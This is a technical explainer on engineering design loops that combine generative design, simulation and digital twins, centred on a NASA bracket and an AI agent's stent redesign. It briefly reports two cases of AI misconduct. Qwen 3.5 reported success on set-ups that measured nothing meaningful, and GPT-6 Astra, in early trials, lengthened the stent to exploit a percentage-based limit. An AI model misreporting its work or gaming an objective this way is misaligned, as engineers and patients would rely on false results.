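# Fast engineering design loops that combine generative design, simulation and digital twins, and the checks needed before manufacture

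## How generative design, simulation and digital twins form one loop

In a fast engineering design loop, software proposes a physical part, calculates how it would behave, scores the result against a stated goal and uses the score to propose a better part. Engineers have long done this by hand, but software now does much of the drawing and calculating, so a cycle that used to take days can take hours, or minutes where the physics is simple. Generative design supplies the shapes and simulation predicts their behaviour. Digital twins, which are models of existing objects updated with measurements, bring evidence from the physical world into the predictions. People use such loops to design medical implants, rocket engines and aircraft structures, but a small metal bracket is enough to show how the three methods work together.

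### One bracket, designed twice

The bracket comes from EXCITE, a NASA balloon mission that studies planets around other stars, and holds a 1.35 kg mirror assembly on the back of a telescope. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022), written by an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, lists the requirements. The bracket must bolt to the assembly at four points and to the telescope at three, and stay clear of the light path. It must survive the jolt of a parachute opening, 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways. Its lowest natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates most readily, must exceed 100 Hz so that the instrument's cooler does not make it shake. The target mass is 0.2 kg.

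A rough calculation shows that the frequency requirement matters most, and that a bracket stiff enough to meet it will mostly be strong enough too. Ten g on 1.35 kg is a force of about 132 newtons, roughly the weight of a full suitcase, which aluminium carries easily. For a light spring of stiffness *k* carrying a mass *m*, the natural frequency is *f* = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*), so 100 Hz with 1.35 kg needs a stiffness of about 530,000 newtons per metre. At that stiffness, the bracket deflects by only a quarter of a millimetre under the full parachute load.

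Two expert engineers first tackled it in the usual way. One drew the shape as a solid model in computer-aided design (CAD) software, the other checked it by simulation, and they passed it back and forth. Their first version was too heavy, so they cut pockets into the second and adjusted the pockets in the third to recover stiffness. After two days, they had a fourth version that met the requirements but would be hard to make with either a milling machine or a metal printer.

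Generative design starts from the requirements instead of a sketch. An engineer marks the regions that must exist, such as the bolt faces, and those that must stay empty. The engineer then enters the loads, material, manufacturing process and goal, which for this bracket was the greatest stiffness at 0.2 kg. Autodesk's software repeatedly calculates the stresses and removes material that carries little stress, a method called topology optimisation. The software produces several editable CAD solids. Encoding the bracket's requirements took one engineer about 30 minutes, and the software ran for about an hour. Counting eight-hour days, human effort fell from 32 hours to half an hour, and elapsed time fell from 16 hours to an hour and a half.

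The software's designs also performed better. McClelland compares them by natural frequency divided by mass. The engineers' third version reached 240 Hz per kilogram, the software's machined design 740 and its printed design 885. This is a single comparison by the developer of the process, and it excludes the engineers' fourth version, which was judged impossible to make. Still, a threefold gap is too large to attribute to the engineers working below their usual standard.

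The loop's calculations use finite-element simulation, which divides the part into a mesh of thousands of small elements and solves the physical equations over them. It takes the part's geometry, its material properties, how it is held and the loads on it, and calculates stresses, deflections and frequencies. In the older routine, a person prepared every run. *Generate physics-aware 3D engineering design concepts with Simcenter PhysicsAI*, from the software vendor Siemens, gives a sales-minded but recognisable description of that routine. An engineer cleans up the geometry, builds the mesh, sets the loads, waits between 20 minutes and a few hours, then thickens a wall and submits the part again, and is on the sixth attempt by Wednesday.

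McClelland calls generative design a layer on top of simulation. The software removes metal wherever the simulated stress is low. If the engineer enters the wrong load, the software will remove metal needed to carry the real load, and the result will look as finished as a correct one.

### What makes a model a digital twin

Under the standard definition, in the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information must flow from the object to the model, and from the model back to what people or controllers do with the object. Either flow may be automatic, human-driven or a mixture. By this definition, neither the bracket's CAD file nor its simulation is a digital twin, though marketers often call both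 by that name.

A CAD file describes a shape that many brackets can share, and a simulation predicts how that shape would respond to assumed loads. Neither changes when an actual bracket loosens or cracks. A digital twin is a model of one particular bracket, updated with measurements from it and used to make decisions about it. If nobody acts on the model, it is a monitoring display. Suppose a sensor showed the bracket's natural frequency falling from 150 to 140 Hz between two flights. Stiffness is proportional to the square of frequency, so the mounting would have lost about 13% of its stiffness. Engineers or software would adjust the model to match, use it to predict whether the frequency would stay above 100 Hz on the next flight, and decide whether to tighten the bolts or replace the part.

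Vendors use the term "digital twin" more loosely than the National Academies do. In *AI Meets Digital Twins* (Albright, 2026), Siemens describes its Digital Twin Composer as a tool that combines "CAD, configuration, simulation results, and sometimes live operational data". Under the National Academies' definition, the result is a digital twin only if it includes the live data. Albright finds that adoption of digital twins is still relatively slow, and a Synopsys executive tells him that they tend to be used for heavy, expensive equipment whose breakdowns justify the modelling effort. Whatever a vendor calls its product, a buyer can ask which physical object the model follows and what decision last changed because that object's data changed.

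A new design has no physical counterpart yet, so it cannot have a twin. The loop instead uses a twin of the previous version or of a prototype to correct what the simulation assumes about loads, materials or joints. In the full loop, field data update the twin and improvements flow back into design. A Siemens manager, in the same interview, describes this in the future tense: "Over time, you'll see more closed-loop improvement".

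### Once round the loop

The table follows the bracket through one full pass of the loop. The middle steps, from candidate design to revision, form an inner loop that runs only in software and may repeat many times before anyone makes a physical part.

| Step | For the bracket | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Bolt positions, loads, 100 Hz, 0.2 kg | People; language models can turn them into input files |
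| Candidate design | A solid shape joining the bolt faces | Software |
| Mesh | The shape divided into small elements | Software, following a set-up that people usually write |
| Solve | Stresses, deflections, frequencies | Software |
| Score | Stiffness at 0.2 kg; every limit met or not | Software, using a rule that people write |
| Revision | Metal moved to where it carries load | Software |
| Prototype | A machined or printed bracket | Machines, with people preparing and finishing |
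| Measurement | Vibration test, then loading to failure | People with instruments |
| Model update | Better material data or joint stiffness | Mostly people |

The inner loop can now run unattended on a much harder part than a bracket. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that a balloon expands inside a narrowed vessel. The metal strains most in the bends of the stent's zigzag struts. The model had to lower that strain without making the opened stent narrower, making it shorten more as it expands, or adding metal. It worked as an AI agent, using tools over a series of steps. It wrote short files that could set about 1650 of the stent's dimensions. A separate program turned each file into a CAD solid, meshed it into some 37,000 elements, simulated the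 expansion and scored the result. Each simulation took about two hours. The agent then received the strain in every bend and link, labelled with the names used in its files, so it could trace a peak to a dimension it could change to try to reduce it. It could also write code to analyse the full results.

Nobody intervened during the run, which took 35 hours and 15 simulations, including that of the original design. The model calls cost US$19. The score fell by 32%, and three quarters of that improvement came from the first round of three designs.

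Before the run started, people wrote the simulation set-up, the objective and limits, the format of the results, and the scheme of adjustable dimensions. The scheme takes the most work, and every new part needs its own. Starostina and colleagues deliberately gave the agent no control over the set-up. When they asked six language models to write one for a simple bar whose best shape was already known, five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest model accepted set-ups that ran without error and reported success but measured the wrong thing.

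Starting from a written brief is harder. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 50 engineering briefs, each with numerical requirements that a program could check. One brief is for an off-road vehicle frame in steel tube that must survive a rollover with a stated margin against buckling. The agents wrote the CAD program and labelled the surfaces where loads and supports act. A controller then meshed the result, ran a free finite-element solver and returned a list of failed requirements with their margins. No design met every requirement in 400 first attempts by agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the longest feedback run, which averaged 68 minutes per brief, the average design met 60.5% of its requirements, but only 9 of the 50 met all of theirs. Both figures matter because a frame can meet most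 of its requirements and still fail by buckling in a rollover.

Stronger models have replaced both of those since May 2026, so the pass rates are probably out of date. Research is also beginning to automate problem set-up. In *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026), an agent set up the engineering analysis as well as running it, on 50 objects in ten categories. Holmes reports in *Text-to-spaceship* that an engineer at Goddard can describe a structure by voice or text. A language model then writes the input file, and an automated chain returns a CAD model, a finite-element model and a stress report. This automates the typing and clicking, but the engineer still decides what the part must do. McClelland tells Holmes that most engineers start sketching before they fully understand the problem, and he sees the shift of attention towards requirements as a main benefit of the method.

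### Parts that reached the test stand

The speed of the outer half of the loop, from prototype to model update, depends on how quickly machine shops can make parts and laboratories can test them. Goddard had four variants of the EXCITE bracket made, two machined and two printed, and vibrated three of them. The lowest natural frequency of each tested bracket was within 3% of the simulated value, a good match by Goddard's standards.

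The simulation predicted strength less accurately than frequency, and the brackets generally failed at loads more than 200% above prediction. McClelland attributes this to taking the peak stress from a single point of the mesh, usually beside a bolt, which is a conservative method. The simulation also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, but the test clearly showed the opposite. McClelland suspects the material data, because the values for the printed alloys came from manufacturers' data sheets and the strength of printed metal depends on the machine and process used. The errors happened to be on the safe side, but a loop choosing between machining and printing on predicted strength would have picked the weaker part, and the good frequency prediction could have given engineers false confidence in that choice.

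Prototyping also involves work by hand. Printed metal parts usually need heat treatment and manual removal of supports, and often some machining. Builds fail often enough that shops commonly have to print again. Goddard machines most of its generated shapes for these reasons.

NASA has used the method for more than brackets. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) lists Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, among the planned users, and *Text-to-Spaceship* (McClelland, 2026) describes a move from balloon brackets to full payload designs. *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, an article in the Australian engineering magazine *create*, reports 60 applications. One is an optical bench, the rigid base that keeps an instrument's optics aligned. Generative design reduced its mass from 3.6 kg to about 600 g and merged about ten parts into one, milled from a single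 block of aluminium. The article gives no test results for the bench, so the bracket is better evidence of how well predictions matched hardware. In the same article, McClelland says that finite-element modelling and vibration testing are still necessary.

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with software called Noyron. The software encodes physical relations, engineering rules and manufacturing limits, and turns a performance specification into a printable engine. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports on two engines that burn methane and liquid oxygen, each with about two tonnes of thrust. A German firm printed both in a copper alloy. The one with a conventional bell-shaped nozzle ran stably at its intended pressure and thrust, with combustion efficiency above 93%. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along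 a central spike. It reached its full chamber pressure of 50 bar but fired only once because of trouble during start-up.

The company itself reported these results and said that Noyron worked without direct human design input, though people wrote Noyron's rules and revise them. After an earlier aerospike firing at Westcott in England in December 2024, TCT Magazine reported that the company would process the data to tune Noyron for its next engines. LEAP 71 is now using the methane results in the same way, to refine start-up and shutdown. Engineers therefore do feed measurements back into the model, at a rate of roughly one test firing a month. In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026), which plans to fly the engine, announced that a Chinese firm had printed an aerospike with ten times the thrust, but test firing was not due until later in the year, so that engine is evidence only about manufacturing.

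In *The Intelligent Workflow*, Grosser (2025) draws on a year of interviews with engineers and executives to argue that better simulation changes the purpose of prototypes from proving a design to calibrating a model. The aerospike fits this only in part. Its firing supplied data for Noyron, but it also showed that this engine had trouble starting, which engineers would want to know before flying it.

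The speed claims in this field are hard to compare because each vendor or laboratory times a different part of the loop, and a shorter time usually means that the claim covers less of it. Siemens claims to design a new electronics housing in under ten seconds, which is the time for one proposal from a feature still labelled experimental. That excludes training the feature on a library of past designs with simulation results, and any independent check of the proposal. McClelland's figure of under 48 hours runs from requirements to machined metal. LEAP 71's claim of less than three weeks from specification to ignition is the only one of the three that includes a physical test.

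### What a score costs, and what it costs to check

Grosser writes that as designs become easier to generate, choosing among them becomes harder for engineers. He uses the term "verification gap" for what happens when software produces plausible shapes that meet every written requirement but fail an unwritten one, such as resistance to fatigue.

For the stent, checking the new designs with a fuller simulation would take much longer than finding them. The agent's 14 designs each cost about $1.40 in model calls and took two hours on one processor core. The loop ran this quickly because it used a reduced model, which simulates the stent's expansion but leaves out damage to the metal and crimping, the step that first squeezes the stent onto its balloon. A fuller model of the whole procedure took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for one of the agent's designs. At 39 hours each, checking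 all 14 one after another would take 23 days, compared with a day and a half for the search, and the designs would still need physical tests.

Starostina and colleagues tested one design from an earlier session in the fuller model. The reduced model had shown 25% less strain than in the original stent. The fuller model confirmed an improvement, but the reduction in strain was only 14%, along with much less damage at the worst spot. It also showed that the new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp and that the tips of neighbouring bends touched at full crimp. No score in the loop could have registered either effect, because the reduced model leaves out crimping.

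## Setting the objective, the limits and the search method

A loop improves the quantity people ask for, within the limits they write down. Anything they leave out, such as crimping in the stent's loop, can get worse unnoticed. Much of the engineering judgement therefore comes before the first simulation, when people turn a written requirement into a mathematical problem, decide how many simulations they can run, and pick a search method that can make progress within that number.

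### The design problem in symbols

The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) sets out the standard form. Collect every number the loop may change, such as a thickness or a radius, into a list *x*. The problem is then:

minimise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*₁(*x*) ≤ 0, *g*₂(*x*) ≤ 0 and so on, with every number in *x* between a lower and an upper bound.

Here *f* is the objective, and each *g* is a limit written so that a design passes if the value is zero or less. A quantity that should be large, such as stiffness, enters *f* with a minus sign. For the EXCITE bracket, the mass limit becomes *g*₁ = mass − 0.2 kg and the frequency limit becomes *g*₂ = 100 Hz − lowest natural frequency. A design with a mass of 0.19 kg and a lowest natural frequency of 95 Hz has *g*₁ = −0.01 kg and *g*₂ = +5 Hz, so it fails on frequency.

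Reversing the subtraction in *g*₂ would require the bracket to vibrate below 100 Hz, and the software would return such a design. In *Search Hardness-Aware LLM-Based Problem Formulation for Expensive Simulation-Driven Design* (2026), language models write the objective and limits, and a checking step looks for this kind of sign error, an objective that conflicts with the limits, penalties counted twice, and missing rules for empty or abnormal designs. These checks work equally well for formulations that people write.

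The stent problem has the same form. Its objective *f* is a measure of strain in the 60 bends, and the table gives the four numerical limits that Starostina and colleagues set. The last column describes the agent's best design, which has 32% less strain.

| Limit | *g*, which must be zero or less | Original stent | Agent's best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner diameter after expansion at least 21.249 mm | 21.249 − diameter | −0.010 | −0.003 |
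| Shortening at most 1.3605 mm | shortening − 1.3605 | −0.030 | −0.159 |
| Metal at most 229.193 mm³ | volume − 229.193 | 0 | −0.646 |
| Length before expansion at most 41 mm | length − 41 | −2.26 | −1.87 |

A limit is called active when the finished design has no margin left on it, and it prevents further improvement. Removing a limit that still has margin would change nothing. In the agent's best stent, the limit on inner diameter is nearly active, with a margin of 0.003 mm. That is less than the 0.005 mm by which the diameter varies when the same stent is rebuilt and remeshed, although the one rebuild of this design passed. Anyone judging a loop's output should ask for these margins, because an optimiser tends to finish at the edge of its limits.

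### What people decide before the search

A load case is one way of loading the part, and the software may remove any material that isn't needed to carry the listed load cases. If there are several, the score has to combine them. Tosca, an industrial optimiser from Dassault Systèmes, includes an example of a square plate with a hole. One load case pulls the plate sideways with 1800 newtons and the other pulls it upwards with 900. The score is the highest stress at the hole's edge in either case, so a shape that does well under one pull but badly under the other still scores badly.

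The objective has to be a single number. Minimising stress, an obvious choice, produces a heavy, overdesigned part, so *Engineering Design Optimization* recommends minimising weight or cost and limiting stress, with a safety factor. When two goals compete, some methods return a range of trade-offs for people to choose from. The book warns that optimisers can return the "right answer to the wrong question" because they exploit weaknesses in a formulation.

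Starostina and colleagues ranked the stent's 60 bends by strain and used the 90th percentile, which only six bends exceed, as the objective. They chose it over peak strain because a single peak depends heavily on the mesh and on the three points that hold the simulated stent in place. Moving those points to another ring, with no change to the design, lowered the strain in the worst bend by 10% but changed the 90th percentile by 1.4%. The 90th percentile does not reflect how far the six highest strains lie above it, so the researchers also examined the peaks of each best design separately.

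Limits are safest as absolute values rather than percentages. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%, as it expands. A 41 mm stent that shortens by the same 1.33 mm scores better, at 3.2%, but doesn't benefit the patient. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra wrote three answers with the knowledge that the part was a stent. Two of them lengthened the stent, which lowers the percentage in the same way. The study therefore sets its shortening limit in millimetres.

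People also decide which dimensions may change. An ordinary parameter study of the stent would use four, such as the width of the struts and the length of their straight legs. Starostina and colleagues let each of the 60 bends differ. Each bend is described by 27 values: its width, a tip narrowing, a shift along the stent, and four numbers for each of up to six small bumps on its edges. That makes 1620 values, and the links between rings and the shared settings bring the total to about 1650. The number of rings was fixed at five, and the choice of which bends carry links was also fixed, so the search could not test designs with six rings or with links on different bends.

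Optimising more variables at once does not always give a better design. In *Optimization is Not Enough*, Olarte Rodríguez, Serhat and colleagues (2026) designed a fibre-composite cantilever beam, choosing both where the material goes and which way its fibres run. Optimising everything at once consistently gave poor or physically meaningless beams, while optimising one kind of variable first and then the other gave better ones. In principle the joint search can reach every design that the staged search can, so with unlimited simulations it should do at least as well. With a limited number, it used too many of them on combinations that an engineer would have ruled out. *Engineering Design Optimization* gives compatible advice to start with a few variables and add more once the optimisation works reliably.

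The last decision is how many simulations to run. At two hours each, 15 simulations run one after another take 30 hours, which is a tolerable wait, but 1,500 would take about four months.

Language models can write a whole study from a plain description, but the weaker ones are not yet safe to use unsupervised. Starostina and colleagues tested six models on a bar with a known best shape, where the aim was to minimise strain when the bar was pulled. Five of the models produced a working study in 10 of 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In five of its other sessions, the simulation of the starting bar never ran. In the remaining three, it reported success with a faulty set-up: a material that could not deform permanently, a pulling force of zero, or no strain at all. A bar with no strain gets a perfect score, so a good score does not show that the set-up is correct.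 Engineers can detect such faults by trying the set-up on a problem with a known answer.

### Choosing a search method

The choice of search method depends mainly on how many variables *x* contains, how many simulations the budget allows, and whether the software can calculate gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each variable would affect the score. Without gradients, the software has to find those effects by trying designs. In an example from *Engineering Design Optimization*, the number of calculations rose as variables were added, from 67 to 206 with gradients and from 103 to over 32,000 without gradients. At two hours each, 32,000 simulations would take more than seven years. The book's rule of thumb is that gradient-free methods become impractical beyond a few tens of variables.

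| Method | What it changes | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-based topology optimisation | Material in every element | Open layout, stiffness as the goal | Blurred edges; hard to use with complex physics |
| Shape optimisation | Surface points of an existing part | Sound design with a local stress peak | Keeps the part's proportions |
| Bayesian optimisation | A handful of chosen dimensions | Slow simulations, few variables | Needs more simulations as variables multiply |
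| Generative model | A whole design at once | Many similar problems, large library of past designs | May break limits; needs refinement |
| AI agent | Any value in a prepared scheme | Many variables, few simulations | Results vary between runs; little evidence so far |

**Density-based topology optimisation** fills the available space with small elements and gives each a density *ρ* between 0, for empty, and 1, for solid. *STORX* (2026), which presents an open-source package for such work, calls it the most popular and most studied kind of topology optimisation. The search needs the intermediate densities so that it can shift material gradually, but a machine shop cannot make half-dense aluminium. The usual remedy is to make intermediate densities a bad bargain. In the formula that *Sequential topology optimization* (2026) gives, the stiffness of an element is

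*E*(*ρ*) = *E*ₘᵢₙ + *ρ*ᵖ (*E*₀ − *E*ₘᵢₙ)

where *E*₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and the exponent *p* is usually 3. *E*ₘᵢₙ is a tiny stiffness that keeps the equations solvable where there is no material; *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) sets it to a billionth of the solid value. With *p* = 3, an element at density 0.5 uses half the metal and has 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the stiffness. Solid aluminium has a stiffness of about 70 gigapascals, so the half-dense element has under 9. The search does better by gathering the metal into solid regions and leaving the rest empty.

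When the goal is stiffness, each cycle needs only one simulation, because the strain energy already calculated in an element gives the benefit of adding metal there. The method can therefore handle thousands of densities at once. Its edges tend to be blurred, and a person or program must convert them into clean CAD. It is of little use for the stent, where it would either cut metal out of the existing struts or search for an entirely new layout.

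**Shape optimisation** starts from a part that already works and moves its surface. After each simulation, Tosca shifts the points of the finite-element mesh slightly, adding metal where stress is high and removing it where stress is low. In Tosca's own plate example, the peak stress fell from 162 to 109 megapascals in five cycles. The result is a reshaped mesh, not a CAD model, and the small local steps change the part's proportions little.

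**Bayesian optimisation** is the usual choice when each simulation is slow and there are few variables. It simulates some initial designs and fits a surrogate that predicts the score of any untried design and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then simulates the design most worth testing, either because its predicted score is good or because little is known about that region, and refits the surrogate. Published rankings of its many variants are a weak guide. In *BOCoDe*, Yu, Hatterer and colleagues (2026) ran 31 Bayesian and evolutionary methods on 307 problems with a budget of 250 evaluations, and none was best overall. On standard test functions, the methods for problems with limits almost always found a design that met those limits. On engineering problems, their success rate fell to between 51% and 91%, depending on the method. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026)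 found that several papers on variants for problems with many variables had left out the strongest competitors or implemented key methods incorrectly.

Bayesian optimisation is impractical for the stent with all 1650 variables. Yu and colleagues begin each search with one random design per variable. At two hours per design, the stent would need four and a half months of simulation before the method could use any results to choose the next design. If an engineer reduced the variables to four shared dimensions, Bayesian optimisation would be a serious option.

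**Generative models** learn from designs that a conventional optimiser has already produced. In *Conditional Flow Matching for ML-Based Inverse Design Problems*, Felder, Habibi and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on flat beams and heat-conducting plates. The beam collection held 4851 optimised designs, so the approach is worthwhile only when an organisation has many similar problems to solve. The model generates a layout in a fraction of a second, and a conventional optimiser then refines it. After refinement, beams from the two better kinds of model were stiffer on average than the reference designs in the collection.

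The proposals do not reliably meet the limits without refinement. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a design over many steps, missed the specified amount of material by 3.8% on the beams and 11.2% on the plates. The newer flow-matching model, which takes a more direct path from noise to design, missed by 0.4% and 1.0%. In *EngiBench* (2025), every generative model tested did poorly at keeping material below its limit. An excess of a few per cent is easy to correct, but a program has to check for it.

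**AI agents** bring general engineering knowledge to the search and can use information in each result beyond its score. The evidence for them is recent and mixed. *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models proposed sensible layouts for particle detectors, but reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error over many simulations, found better ones. Many of the models' raw proposals also broke hard limits on space or budget, so a program first had to change each one into an allowed design. The models included GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. More recently, *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) used an agent to design building energy systems. The agent came within 1% of the best design in about 20 simulations, while the best conventional method needed about 190.

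Combining an agent with a numerical optimiser often works well. *AutoMS* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used language models to interpret a request and manage the work, and a numerical search to make the fine adjustments. It succeeded 84% of the time on 17 problems in designing the internal structure of materials, compared with 65% for Bayesian optimisation.

### The rules of the stent study

With a budget of 15 simulations, a small change in the rules can determine which method performs best. Starostina and colleagues set their rules before the first call to the model.

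They set the objective, limits and tolerances in advance, and committed to reporting any later interpretation alongside the original. The limits were hard constraints. A design that could not be built, meshed or solved still counted against the simulation budget and could never count as a success, so no method could gain an advantage by proposing designs that broke the software. Two designs counted as different only if their scores differed by more than the variation caused by rebuilding the same design.

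The scores are noisy because every design gets a new mesh, and a slightly different mesh gives a slightly different strain. To measure this noise, the researchers thinned the struts of four designs by a negligible 0.001 mm, then meshed and simulated them again. The scores moved by 0.0008 to 0.0031, from which the researchers estimated a typical scatter of 0.0015 for one score. The difference between two scores scatters √2 times as much, and they doubled that for safety to get a threshold of 0.004. The original stent scored 0.1604, so they counted a gain below about 2.5% as no gain. All four rebuilds scored worse than the originals, which reflects a small selection bias because the originals had been picked for their good scores.

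The limit on shortening needed more care because shortening varies widely between rebuilds. The agent worked to a limit of 1.3605 mm, but when the researchers compared the agent with Tosca, they counted a design as failing only if it exceeded that limit by more than the measured noise of 0.17 mm. The agent's best design passes with or without this allowance.

### The agent's run

GPT-6 Astra began with three different ideas. Longer legs cut the score by 15% but left the expanded stent too narrow. Widening the tips of the bends and shortening the legs raised the strain. The third design reshaped the edges of every bend and altered the links, which cut the score by 24%. It failed the shortening limit the agent had been given by 0.08 mm, but met the looser limit used in the comparison.

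The agent kept the third idea and lengthened the legs, first by 13% and then by 21%, which brought the shortening well inside its limit. In its last two rounds, it adjusted single bends by a few hundredths of a millimetre, too little to change the score by more than the noise. The thirteenth of its 14 designs was the best, with a score of 0.1085. The gain of 0.052 is 13 times the noise threshold.

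The agent was free to set 1650 values, but most of its designs can be described with only 27 to 40 numbers, because they used two or three bend shapes and copied each one to every bend of the same kind. A conventional optimiser could have searched those numbers if someone had first thought of grouping the bends this way. A large part of the agent's contribution was choosing the grouping and changing it in response to the results.

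The researchers tested whether the agent was using the simulation results or relying on what it already knew about stents. They replayed the run up to a certain point, swapped the strain figures between similar bends, and asked the agent for the next designs. Of the 18 bends it expected to be among the most strained, 14 were in the top five according to the false figures and one was in the true top five. When it was given the true figures, 12 of the 18 bends it named were in the true top five. Late in the run, false figures also led it to stop reinforcing the bends with the highest true strain. The agent's first idea had come mostly from prior knowledge, but it also used the simulation results. The test had only two continuations of each kind, so it shows a pattern but can't reliably measure how strong that pattern is.

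### Tosca from the same start

Tosca started with the same original stent, the same limit of 15 simulations and the same scoring program. It could move about 17,600 surface points, ten times the number of values the agent could change. By its third simulation it had lowered the score by 10%, to 0.1444, and it never improved on that.

Tosca's target was the peak stress on the surfaces it was allowed to move. That stress kept falling until it was 39% below its starting value, while the score gradually rose again to between 0.146 and 0.155. The set-up held small patches around the links and supports fixed and left them out of the target. Strain built up in these patches as Tosca reduced the stress on the movable surfaces next to them.

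The material model made this worse. Its data ended at a strain of about 0.18, and it held stress constant beyond that point. The worst element reached a strain of 0.47, but its stress was no higher than at 0.18. Tosca's target showed steady progress, and even a stress target that included the patches would have given little warning.

Tosca did much better when it started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had suggested in a single reply during an earlier trial. That design had struts of uniform width, without the narrowed tips, and scored 7.5% below the original. Tosca improved it by a further 14%, or 12% when the researchers remeshed both versions. The table compares the best valid designs with the original stent.

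| Best valid design | Score | Most strained bend | Most strained element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −32% | −32% | −32% |
| Tosca, from the original | −10% | −3% | +5% |
| Tosca, from the agent's one-reply design | −20% | −21% | −17% |

The original stent needed different proportions, which Tosca could not produce by moving the surface slightly. The comparison also favoured the agent in some respects, because the agent had the exact objective and every limit, while Tosca had a substitute objective and a limit only on metal volume. Two set-ups closer to the real objective did not beat the original stent in the simulations they ran. Starostina and colleagues say that an expert might well optimise this stent with Tosca by using a different set-up.

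The gap is smaller on easier problems. On Tosca's own plate example, agents using four different language models had up to 26 values to set and beat Tosca in 9 of 12 runs. The researchers also tested a single bend with four adjustable dimensions, allowing 12 simulations after the first. Bayesian optimisation lowered the strain by 9% to 15%, and the language-model sessions that used the full budget lowered it by 10% to 22%. When there are fewer dimensions than simulations, a good conventional optimiser is a reasonable first choice, and it needs no language-model calls.

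### The check outside the loop

In its closing summary, the agent wrote of its best stent that "these simulation results are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation". No one has yet run a fuller simulation of that design. The held-out check used the earlier design with the 25% lower score, which came from pilot sessions held while the researchers were still developing the loop.

The fuller model represents damage as the growth of tiny voids in the metal. When voids fill about 0.3% of the volume at some spot, they begin to join up, and the metal there starts to fail. The check used a different magnesium alloy from the one used in the loop, and this alloy accumulates damage quickly.

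| After crimping and expansion | Original | Agent's pilot design |
|---|---|---|
| Strain, 90th percentile of the bends | – | 14% lower |
| Strain, worst bend | – | 24% lower |
| Stent diameter at which the worst spot starts to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Voids at the worst spot, fully expanded | 3.4% | 1.2% (63% less before rounding) |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
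| Force needed to crimp | – | About 16% higher |

The new design reduced strain at the worst spots by spreading it over more of the stent, but this left about a quarter more metal past the point where failure begins. It still counted as an improvement because the objective measured only the strain in the worst bends, not the amount of damaged metal. An engineer could add a limit on that amount, but only in a simulation that models damage.

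A 32% gain in the loop can't be scaled to predict a gain of about 18% in the fuller model, because the pilot and later designs are too different. The pilot design thinned the struts from 0.96 to 0.78 mm, whereas the later one kept them at about 0.97 mm and lengthened the legs. Crimping could affect them quite differently. Running the fuller model on the pilot design takes 39 hours, which is practical.

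### What two runs on one part can show

The study shows that an AI agent can improve a part with over a thousand adjustable values in 15 simulations. The result matters even if the agent doesn't always succeed, because it was previously unclear whether a language model could do this at all.

The pilot sessions lowered the score by 26% and the final run by 32%, but these results don't establish how often the agent would succeed. They are not independent trials, because people extended the scheme of dimensions during the pilot whenever the agent asked for a change the scheme could not express, and the final run started with those additions. Even two independent successes would be weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeded in only one run out of four would still succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time.

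The smaller problems suggest that results vary considerably between runs of the same model. On the plate, three runs of GPT-6 Astra ended with peak stresses of 95, 102 and 103 megapascals, and three runs of Mistral Large 4 ended with 105, 107 and 126. The industrial tool, Tosca, reached 109. A buyer who had seen only one Mistral run could have concluded either that Mistral was better than Tosca or that it was much worse.

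How much the agent can improve a part also depends on the original design. The original stent comes from an openly published research design, and its narrowed tips were a weakness the agent could correct. A commercial stent refined over many years might have much less room for improvement.

Repeating the run would at least test its reliability. Ten more runs of the stent would cost about $200 in model calls and, at 35 hours each, take about two weeks if run one after another.

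## Choosing the simulation that scores each design

Simulation would take up most of those two weeks, so faster scoring would let a loop try more designs in the same time. Faster scoring leaves something out, though, which matters if it changes which design scores best.

### Full simulations, reduced models and surrogates

A full simulation solves the physical equations for every effect the engineers think matters. A reduced model also solves equations, but for fewer effects or on a coarser mesh. A surrogate predicts what a simulation would calculate without solving the equations, using a pattern learned from earlier simulations.

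| | What it computes | Cost per design | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | All the physics the engineers chose to include | Stent: 17 to 39 hours | Effects nobody thought to include |
| Reduced model | A simpler version of the same physics | Stent: 2 hours | Known effects, such as the stent's crimping and damage |
| Surrogate | A prediction of the simulation's result | Car surface pressure: 0.03 to 2 seconds, once trained | Whatever its training cases lack |

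Car aerodynamics gives a sense of how many more simulations simpler physics allows. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings behind several public collections of simulated cars. DrivAerML follows the larger eddies in the air over time, on a mesh of about 160 million cells, and contains 500 simulations. DrivAerNet++ treats the flow as steady, replaces all the turbulence with an averaged model, uses about 24 million cells and contains 8,000 simulations. The steady version may be good enough to rank car bodies by drag, but it can't predict how a wake shakes the car, because its simulated flow doesn't change with time.

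A surrogate leaves out whatever the simulation behind its training cases leaves out. For example, a surrogate trained on the stent's reduced model could never predict crimping force, no matter how many cases it had.

### How a surrogate learns from solved cases

Training a neural surrogate takes five steps:

1. Engineers choose designs that cover the range the loop will search, and simulate each one.
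2. They set some of the solved cases aside for checking.
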